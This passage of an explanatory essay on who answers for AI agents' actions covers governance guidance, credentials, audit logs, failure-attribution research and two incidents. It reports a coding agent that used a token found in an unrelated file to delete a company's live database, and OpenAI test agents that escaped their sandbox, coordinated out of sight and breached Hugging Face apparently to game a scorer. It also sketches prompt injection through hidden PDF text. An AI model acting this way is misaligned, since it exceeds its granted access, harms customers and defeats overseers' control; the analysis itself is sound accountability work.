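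IMDA suggests dividing the work inside an organisation among four groups. Leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for, which data agents may see and how staff escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set the minimum safeguards and attack the agents to find weaknesses. Users have to follow the usage policies, attend training and report faults.

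These are groups, and "leaders" covers everyone from the board to department heads, so a company still has to choose a person. One of IMDA's examples comes closer to identifying one. At PwC Singapore, three agents draft sections of internal reports, and a "use case owner" remains accountable for using them responsibly and ensuring suitable human oversight. Separate teams advise on risk and build the system, and specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. The use case owner is in much the same position as the bank's head of customer service.

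Contracts with outside parties should settle who handles security, performance and data protection. IMDA advises companies to ask their suppliers for tokens with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools each agent used. If the supplier can't provide these, the company can look for another product, build its own or limit what the agent can access. Even a small clinic with no bargaining power can always keep patient records out of an agent's reach, because it needs nobody's agreement to do so. The pharmaceutical company MSD also limits access. Many of its software suppliers now include agents in their products, and by default MSD confines each agent to its supplier's own software.

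IMDA wants every agent's identity to be traceable to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A bank whose agents create thousands of short-lived sub-agents can't assign an employee to each one, so it needs the last option, even though that option looks odd in a framework about human accountability. It works if the chain of supervisors ends with a person. IMDA's wording doesn't require this, so the bank would be wise to put the requirement in writing. Naming a department has the same weakness as naming a team. Records should also show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, so that an investigator can separate refunds that customers requested from refunds that the assistant started by itself.

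As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This would prevent some confused deputies, but not the one that deleted the firewall logs. The update agent had wide permissions from its own role, which IMDA also allows, so the employee only had to ask it to delete the logs. To stop him, the system would have to check that both the agent and the person asking are allowed to delete logs. IMDA accepts that this is difficult for today's identity systems. They are generally designed for one individual with fixed permissions, whereas an agent may serve several people with different permissions and create sub-agents while it works.

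The framework also lists the agent actions that a person should approve: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has chosen to reserve, such as purchases above a certain price. IMDA counts sending a message, making a payment and permanently deleting data as irreversible. If a supervisor is unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default.

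Tencent, the Chinese technology company, uses these checkpoints in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without approval, but it needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval to run a command is permanent for that project or command, which brings back the problem of permissions that someone checks only once. Tencent tries to compensate with monitoring. If a developer has allowed a command that fetches documentation from a website, and a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. The developer then relies on the monitoring to detect the danger, because her earlier approval still allows the command to run.

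IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate may mean they approve everything. But a careful reviewer will also approve nearly all requests when most are harmless, as the figures for Claude Code showed.

### Tying a credential to a person and a purpose

A recorded chain of permission is more useful if a computer can check it before the agent acts. IMDA describes a working version from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The agent calculates salaries and compulsory contributions, checks expense claims and arranges the bank transfer.

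Before each payroll, the human resources director issues the agent a *verifiable credential*, a digital statement with a cryptographic signature. Such a signature requires a secret key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Terminal 3's credential sets out which employees' records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the most the agent may transfer in total, which is the base salaries plus a margin.

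Every action then passes through a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer's hardware that keeps other software from reading or changing what happens inside. The environment checks each action against the credential, and blocks and logs anything outside the credential's limits. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details also stay inside the environment. The agent receives reference codes instead, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal the actual data.

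The payroll credential shows that a particular person authorised this kind of payment, for this month, up to this amount. This is a big improvement on the bank's token, which shows only that some account may make refunds.

The authorisation covers a single payroll cycle, so it should expire automatically when the cycle ends. Terminal 3 doesn't explain how the director would cancel it halfway through. Usually, the checker consults a list of cancelled credentials. If it reads the list only once, early each morning, a credential that the director cancels at ten stays usable until the next day. The cancellation also has to apply to any sub-agents to which the agent has passed its authority.

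The credential limits the damage from a mistake, but it can't show that an action within those limits is right. If base salaries come to £500,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can transfer up to £525,000. Suppose genuine expenses are £3,000 that month and a dishonest employee gets the agent to accept £20,000 in false claims, each below the limit for a single claim. The total is £523,000, so the payment goes through with a valid signature from the director. She authorised the ceiling but didn't know about the claims. Her signature also doesn't prove that she read the limits before signing.

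A credential also cannot show that the agent understood the job. *Tom's Hardware* reported that a Claude agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). A credential that let the agent change those files might well have let it delete them too.

Terminal 3 is describing its own technology, and IMDA gives no test results for it. The limits also apply only to payments that go through the protected hardware, so an agent that finds another way to pay, with a different credential, can bypass them all.

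### The PocketOS deletion

An agent found another credential at PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the following day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

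The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a unit of cloud storage. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold PocketOS's live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

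The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

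Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When *Tom's Hardware* reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

| | What it controlled | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the customer | Where it kept the token, its own rules for the agent, and whether it had a backup elsewhere | It didn't know the token could delete data, and both Cursor and Railway had failed |
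| Cursor, the tool maker | The agent's standing instructions, and which actions needed approval | Nothing that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Anthropic, the model developer | How the model tends to behave when something blocks its task | Nothing that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Railway, the cloud provider | What each token allowed, how clearly customers could see this, and whether a deletion took effect at once | The token had more access than the work required, and deletions can now be undone for 48 hours |

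Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token could in effect do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace or project, or even to one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, covering the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

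Crane seems to be wrong that no narrower tokens existed, but he has a point about the lack of limits on operations. The ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ in which parts of an account they cover, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user logs into with a Railway account. A token confined to the live project might therefore still have been able to delete the live database, though one confined to the staging environment should not have been.

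Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disaster. Crane had no way of knowing this, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

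People on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He was right that nobody at PocketOS decided the agent should be able to delete the database. But the token was on a developer's machine, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) notes, in a file the agent could read. In practice, an agent's authority includes every credential it can reach, whether or not its owner meant to grant it. To find out what the bank's assistant could do, the engineering lead would have to read the list of permissions the bank approved and also search the computer the assistant runs on for forgotten passwords.

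The American Bazaar reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes found and used authentication tokens that belonged to other users. If so, Anthropic knew that the model might behave this way, even if it couldn't have known about PocketOS. Publishing the finding helps only if it reaches customers who use the model through another company's product. Crane's post suggests that he expected the most expensive model, with explicit safety rules, to be safe enough.

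#### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane treats this as the agent's testimony, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model writes out while it works may not faithfully explain its actions.

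The confession is more useful as a clue to the agent's instructions. It quoted an order never to guess, which is too general to block any particular command, and a rule against destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command. A sensible person would have understood the spirit of both rules, but neither mentioned deleting stored data, and both were only sentences in a prompt.

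Crane rightly concluded from this that a model can ignore its instructions, so the systems the agent calls have to enforce the limits. IMDA likewise prefers controls that stop an agent from using a tool over prompts that ask it not to.

#### Who could have prevented it

As with the three safeguards against prompt injection, any of several parties could have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it. Cursor could have required a person to approve the request. Anthropic could have trained the model to stop and ask when it lacked a credential, though no developer can guarantee that a model always will. Railway could have delayed the deletion.

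Railway probably had the easiest fix. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its *API*, which other programs use to send it commands, deleted volumes immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API within about a week of the incident. Under Reed and colleagues' approach, Railway bears a large share of the responsibility because it had the knowledge, the control and a tested solution.

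Crane wanted a stronger safeguard, a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. But many companies use the same API for scripts that run unattended, and a confirmation text in the middle of the night would stop them. A delay lets the scripts continue, but it protects the customer only if someone notices the loss in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon. PocketOS would have noticed by then because rental offices open on Saturdays, but an accountancy firm that closes for a long weekend might not. A delay on deletions also doesn't protect against leaks.

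Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect to Railway through a special server, where the user logs in with a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The tokens are short-lived, and nobody has to store one on disk. He says the server offers only predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, as the procurement agent did. The server also wouldn't restrain an agent that finds an old token with full access in a forgotten file, so customers also have to find and cancel those tokens.

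Railway stored the database that the agent deleted, but in this incident it neither built nor ran the agent, so existing definitions of who is responsible for an AI system fit it badly. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as the deployer and, in its *Cursor* entry, Cursor as the developer. ETSI's standard would probably give Railway no duties as a developer or system operator, even though Railway could have made the deletion harmless. Any company whose systems accept commands from a customer's software may now be in this position, even if it has nothing to do with AI.

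The car rental firms had bought their software from PocketOS. They hadn't chosen Cursor, Claude or Railway, and most had probably never heard of the token. Crane blamed his suppliers and contacted lawyers, but he also spent that Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings. That was his job under the rule that the final deployer answers first, even if a supplier turns out to owe him money.

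## Records that let a failure be traced

After his company's database disappeared, Crane asked the agent what it had done. Records made at the time are better evidence than an agent's later explanation. An *audit trail* is a record of who or what did something in a system, and when. Suppose the bank's assistant orders a replacement card that ends up with a thief. An investigator will want to know which model version was running, what instructions, data and permissions it had, what it did, and who approved the order. She will also want to know who accepted the risk of letting the assistant order cards.

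### What the ETSI standard requires

The standard from ETSI covers most of these questions, but the answers sit with several companies.

| The investigator's question | What the standard asks for | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and components ran? | An inventory of assets and how they connect (5.2.1-1), and fingerprints of released model components (5.2.4-1.2), both required | Every company for its own assets; developers for the fingerprints |
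| How did the developers design and train it? | An audit trail of the design and maintenance plans (5.2.4-1), and the origin of public training data (5.2.4-2), both required | Developers |
| What instructions did it have? | An audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3), required; a log of changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3), recommended | Developers |
| What could it access? | Only the connections listed in the inventory (5.2.1-1) | Every company for its own assets |
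| What did it do? | A log of system and user actions (5.4.2-1), required | System operators |
| Who approved the action? | Nothing explicit | Perhaps system operators, under 5.4.2-1 |
| Who accepted the risk? | Nothing | No one |

A reviewer who clicks "approve" is arguably a user of the system, so the operator's log may have to include her click. No provision requires a record of who accepted a risk. The bank's own rules already require whoever accepts a risk to sign a dated statement, so its log only needs to reference the right statement.

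ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail that includes the management of prompts, but it only recommends a log of changes to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model. It is hard to keep such a trail without logging the changes, so an auditor should probably treat the log as compulsory. Developers "can" show the log to operators but don't have to, so an operator such as a bank needs a term in its contract if it wants to see it. ETSI also sets no minimum period for keeping logs.

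A log of "system and user actions" might leave out the inputs the model received before it acted. To measure how much this matters, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had an AI agent study the records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems and name the component and step at fault in each. With full records, it named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Restoring the description of the system but not the inputs raised accuracy on the step only to 19%, so most of that loss came from the missing inputs.

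Storing all this text should cost companies little. If the bank's assistant takes 6,000 actions a day and each one needs 200 kilobytes of text, a year's log comes to about 438 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2p per gigabyte a month, storing it would cost less than £9 a month. Companies have more reason to object to the cost when agents work from screenshots or video. For text, protecting and reading the log costs much more than storing it.

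### Hashes, chained logs and bills of materials

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with d7a8fbb3. If you add a full stop to the sentence, the fingerprint starts with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

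If the integrator downloads a translation model, it can calculate the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one the developer published. A match shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not that it is safe. The malicious October version of LiteLLM would probably have passed this check, because the attacker released it through LiteLLM's own process. The bank can't run the check on a model it only rents, because it never receives the file, so it has to trust the version name the supplier reports.

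Hashes can also make a log *tamper-evident*, so that changes to it show. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards, so the bank should send the latest one to its outside auditor each evening. The auditor could then detect changes to any entries except those added since the last fingerprint was sent. Hashes cannot reveal an action that the software never logged.

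In its guide to the standard, ETSI suggests *write-once* storage for critical systems with compliance requirements. People can add and read entries in this storage but not change them. It would have protected the firewall logs that the employee got an agent to delete, provided they had already been saved there.

A *bill of materials* lists each component in a piece of software, with its name, version, supplier and ideally its fingerprint. If the bank had had one for its assistant, it could have found out within minutes on 21 October whether it was running the malicious LiteLLM version. The inventory ETSI requires may not be enough, because each company lists its own assets. The bank could list the assistant as one item, while LiteLLM appears only in the integrator's inventory. The bank therefore needs the integrator's list too. A program should produce a new list with every release, because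 people forget to update lists by hand.

Suppliers may refuse to hand over such details because system prompts and training data are trade secrets. As a compromise, the integrator can give the bank a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each system prompt on the day it comes into use, and keep the prompt itself private. If something goes wrong, the integrator shows the prompt to an investigator bound by confidentiality, who checks it against the hash. This prevents the integrator from substituting a more careful prompt after the event. The integrator could still refuse to show the prompt, so the contract has to specify when it must disclose it.

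### What one log entry proves

This is an invented entry for a card order at the bank. The fingerprints are cut short.

| Field | Entry | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; 3 November 2026, 14:11:03 | Bank |
| Agent | Card assistant, release 3.2 | Integrator |
| Model | Version of 14 October | Model company |
| System prompt | Version 17, fingerprint 9c41… | Integrator |
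| Acting for | Customer 7f3a, chat 5520 | Bank |
| Permission used | Order replacement cards, granted by the head of customer service until 31 December | Bank |
| What it had read | Customer's message, fingerprint 03be…; uploaded PDF, fingerprint b2e7… | Bank |
| Action | Ordered a card to an address that changed 12 days earlier | Bank |
| Approval | Order reviewer's account, 14:11:02, four and a half minutes after the request | Bank |
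| Accepted risk | Statement 12, signed by the head of customer service on 1 September, lapses 1 March | Bank |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint 41d0… | Anyone with a copy of the log |

If the fingerprints match the auditor's copy, the entry is good evidence that the assistant ordered this card, with a valid permission, after someone using the reviewer's account approved it. It doesn't prove that the reviewer read the order, or even that she was the one who approved it. The customer's identity is also uncertain, since a thief may have logged in with the customer's password.

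Above all, the entry doesn't show why the model ordered the card. The real customer or a thief may have asked for it, or the PDF may have contained a hidden instruction, and the entry would look the same in each case. Adding the model's written reasoning would give the investigator a clue but not proof, as with the PocketOS agent's confession.

The investigator can learn more by experiment. Suppose she opens the PDF, finds white text telling the assistant to order a card, and runs the same chat 100 times with the text and 100 times without it. The assistant orders a card 70 times with the text and twice without. If the text never prevents an order, about 68 of the 70 orders happened because of it, so there is roughly a 97% chance that it caused the original order too. She still wouldn't know why the model followed instructions in a stranger's document. The test requires the model version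 that placed the original order, so the bank should ask its suppliers to keep old versions available for some months after replacing them.

#### The log as a privacy risk

A log this detailed holds a second copy of the customer messages and documents the bank is trying to protect, so an attacker who steals it may not need to attack the assistant. ETSI's guide advises companies to consider the risks of logging personal data when they assess a system's effect on privacy. Write-once storage makes the problem worse because it can prevent the bank from deleting chat transcripts after 90 days, as it wants to do.

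The bank can keep the transcripts in a separate encrypted store and put only their fingerprints in the permanent log, as the sample entry does. After 90 days it deletes the text, and the chain of fingerprints stays intact. But an investigator who learns of an attack on day 120 can't read what the model read. Keeping the text longer would help her but expose more customers, and I don't think the bank can avoid this trade-off.

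A fingerprint doesn't keep a short item private. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a thief could calculate the fingerprint of every one and look for a match. The bank has to mix a long secret value into each number before calculating its fingerprint.

### Records that nobody acts on

A more basic objection is that records document bad decisions without improving them. LiteLLM's staff had listed the exposed master key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The standard allows something similar. It requires operators to log actions but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so a company could conform with excellent logs that no one opens until after a breach.

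Records can still change behaviour if someone has to use them. The head of customer service may read a risk statement more carefully if her name will appear beside every order that relies on it. Each month, the security chief could also pick one action at random and, as a drill, time how long her staff take to answer the investigator's questions. If they need three days to find out which system prompt was running, the bank learns this before a real failure.

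### Using AI to find the step that failed

Reading logs to trace a failure takes skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset, Who&When, to test how well language models do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together on questions that often required web research. Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have let the system succeed. The labelling took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first answers.

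The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. Their best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have named the right step about 12% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Results have improved a lot since then. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, use a model to map how each step uses information from earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards through the map. Their method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. Part of the gain comes from newer models, since the best of the three 2025 methods identified the right step in 31.5% of failures when the team reran it with the same model.

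Failures are still hard to trace in longer logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly asked several models which agent and step caused each failure. On the longer Who&When runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested a method that selects the steps most closely connected to the final result. Across 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, it found the exact step in 23.6%, more than any of the eight other methods they tested on the same failures, and came within five steps in 36.2%.

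Some of the highest scores are weak evidence of how well a method traces real failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, whose creators made 12,326 failures by inserting an error into runs that had succeeded. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found 90.9% of the faulty steps in the dataset's text runs. The same method found 27.1% of the faulty steps in the naturally occurring failures that Chen and colleagues had collected, even after it was retrained on those failures.

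Inserted errors seem to leave traces that have nothing to do with the mistake. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that one of the dataset's agent systems stopped writing out its reasoning right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Someone could therefore find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading the text. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. A company buying a tool for finding failures should ask how it performed on failures that occurred naturally.

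A bank could use these tools to decide which part of a long log to read first. They also work better across many failures than on one. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often overall, so the bank could use such results to decide where to spend its repair budget. It shouldn't use the tools to decide whether to blame a particular employee or supplier, because in long runs they usually miss the exact step where the decisive error occurred.

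The Who&When agents got their answers wrong without anyone attacking them. An attacker could also try to mislead whoever traces the failure, by hiding instructions in the text that an agent reads. Another language model may later read the same text in the log, and the hidden instructions could direct it to blame something else.

#### Whose step counts as the mistake

Even a perfect tool's answer would depend on how it defined fault. In the earlier example of three safeguards, correcting any one of the model, the integrator's filter or the bank's outgoing check would have prevented the breach. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the fault lies with the earliest of these, so the integrator is at fault if its filter reads a document before the model does. If the integrator moves the filter to after the model, the model company is at fault instead, though nobody has become more careless.

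Chen and colleagues use a different rule. If a later component is meant to catch an error and misses it, they blame that component, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under their rule, the bank's outgoing check is at fault. Two tools could analyze the same log correctly and attribute the failure to different companies. *SIRCA* (2026) presents a method that can return several causes for one failure, which suits this case better. However, the method needs an extra stage to reduce them to one when a test such as Who&When requires a single answer.

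### A register of AI systems and their owners

An outsider can't use logs to trace a failure without knowing whose logs to ask for. The volunteer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked had this problem because nobody could identify the agent's operator. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register as part of a design they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture.

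A company would register its AI system and the system's data as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified people or companies. Cryptography would bind each object to a *smart legal instrument*, a legal document that software can evaluate. When the AI system tried to act, software would check the action against this document and the laws in force at the time. The responsible company could also revoke the system's authority.

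An entry for the bank's assistant could name the bank, the integrator and the model company, and specify which layer each one controls. An injured customer and the bank could then both identify suppliers they would otherwise never have heard of. The entry wouldn't divide the blame among the companies, but the customer's lawyer would know which ones to contact.

The full design would be expensive because every registered company would have to draft these instruments and revise them as its systems changed. Checking every action beforehand would also take time, and if the checking service failed, the bank's agents would either stop or carry on unchecked. The register would show in detail which companies depend on which suppliers, information that competitors and attackers would like to see. Turning law into software is also hard, because many legal duties depend on what is "reasonable", which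 courts often decide only after the event.

Blycha and colleagues say the design's limits include drafting, liability that remains under ordinary common law, and participants who stay outside the framework. The last is probably the most serious for security. A criminal won't register an agent honestly, and might use the name of a company that exists only on paper. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would keep out many criminals' agents, but also hobbyists and small firms that can't afford the process.

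They warn of broad economic instability if governments don't adopt legal controls of this general kind quickly enough. That is a large claim, given that the design still leaves open who governs the register, what attacks it must withstand and whether tests support it. A much smaller register might be worth trying first. It could hold only an agent's identifier, the legal name of its operator and a contact who can switch the agent off at any hour, so that someone like the volunteer would at least have a person to call. Websites could require an entry before letting an agent post or contribute code.

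## How an incident is investigated: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. Since then both companies, a team of outside researchers and the California Attorney General have investigated. They have learned a lot about what the agents did, but much less about who at OpenAI made the decisions that allowed it.

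### From the first warnings to the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep agents off the internet. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release.

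This timeline follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The last column gives the people involved as OpenAI describes them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave messages for each other | "An internal team" notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
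| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of a shared software service | OpenAI takes the service offline and blocks the routes it knows about |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | No one identified |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't detect the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | No one identified |
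| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the tests | Security responders |

The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself, but the two companies made the connection in a day by comparing their evidence.

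### The decisions people made

The agents exploited flaws that the software's maker didn't know about, and OpenAI could hardly have foreseen those particular flaws. But people at OpenAI chose the conditions of the test. They connected agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other to one shared service, and until July many of the agents used the same login for it.

OpenAI also set the agents some tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI looked into this after the test's creators said some of the tasks might be impossible. Its report doesn't make clear whether anyone considered, before the tests, how a model trained never to give up would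 respond to a task it couldn't do.

The advice of 27 June is easier to fault in hindsight than it was at the time, because an agent that probes the network during a hacking test looks like it is doing the test. But the responders had already worked out that agents were passing messages and using the shared service as a way into other systems, and another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. What others in the company knew had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests permanently. The bank's escalation route is meant to prevent this failure.

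The restart on 7 July seems the most important decision, because it came two days after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its own services. OpenAI had fixed the problems it knew about, but the agents found another way out the next day. Its report says only that the tests "resumed on July 7". In its account of these events, OpenAI doesn't identify who approved the restart, who designed the sandbox, who agreed to run this model without the usual safeguards, or who was responsible for watching the agents that week. It also doesn't mention anyone signing a statement to accept the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* clearly states who decides on a release, but OpenAI didn't plan to release the model that did most of the damage.

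OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response, which suggests that responsibility for it was scattered before. A separate review of how the company responds when models misbehave in training and tests could answer some of the questions about people.

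The company's review had some independent supervision. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, would oversee it. That is better than leaving it to the managers who ran the tests, but the committee already oversees safety at OpenAI, so it was partly reviewing the results of its own work. OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way because courts may let them keep work done for their lawyers confidential. As a result, the public may never see the findings behind the published report.

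### What METR was allowed to examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on the same day as OpenAI's. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

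Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The researchers found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The motive matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop an agent trying to fool the scorer. It makes little difference to who is responsible, because people at OpenAI set the tasks and built the sandbox in either case.

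The researchers' terms limited what they could find out about those people. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warnings in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI investigated, and its planned fixes. The researchers asked what the agents did and why, so their report was unlikely to establish who approved the restart.

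They also had little time. They worked from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and to read them all during their six days on site, each of the three would have had to finish about 70 a day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. In return, the researchers could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text saying so, and they state that it hadn't. This is a good safeguard because readers who can't see the missing passages at least learn whether they matter. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice when they raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

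The researchers admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and readers have no particular reason to doubt them. But even honest investigators aren't fully independent if they need the company's goodwill to investigate the next incident, and no contract could remove that difficulty.

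METR had called in July for companies to log incidents like this one and for independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. It wanted investigators to examine what "motives" drove the agents and how training had produced those motives. Those are good questions, but they don't cover the managers' role.

### What Hugging Face could tell

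Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its own systems, but not the decisions at OpenAI that had let them out. It concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, but had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or applications (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

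On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. He was probably right, but a company can be careless without meaning any harm, and neither company had finished investigating. Hugging Face also had reasons not to press OpenAI about its responsibility. OpenAI was its customer, and the agents had got in partly through flaws in Hugging Face's own systems and credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet. As with the bank's three safeguards, several parties could each have prevented the break-in.

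### California's complaint

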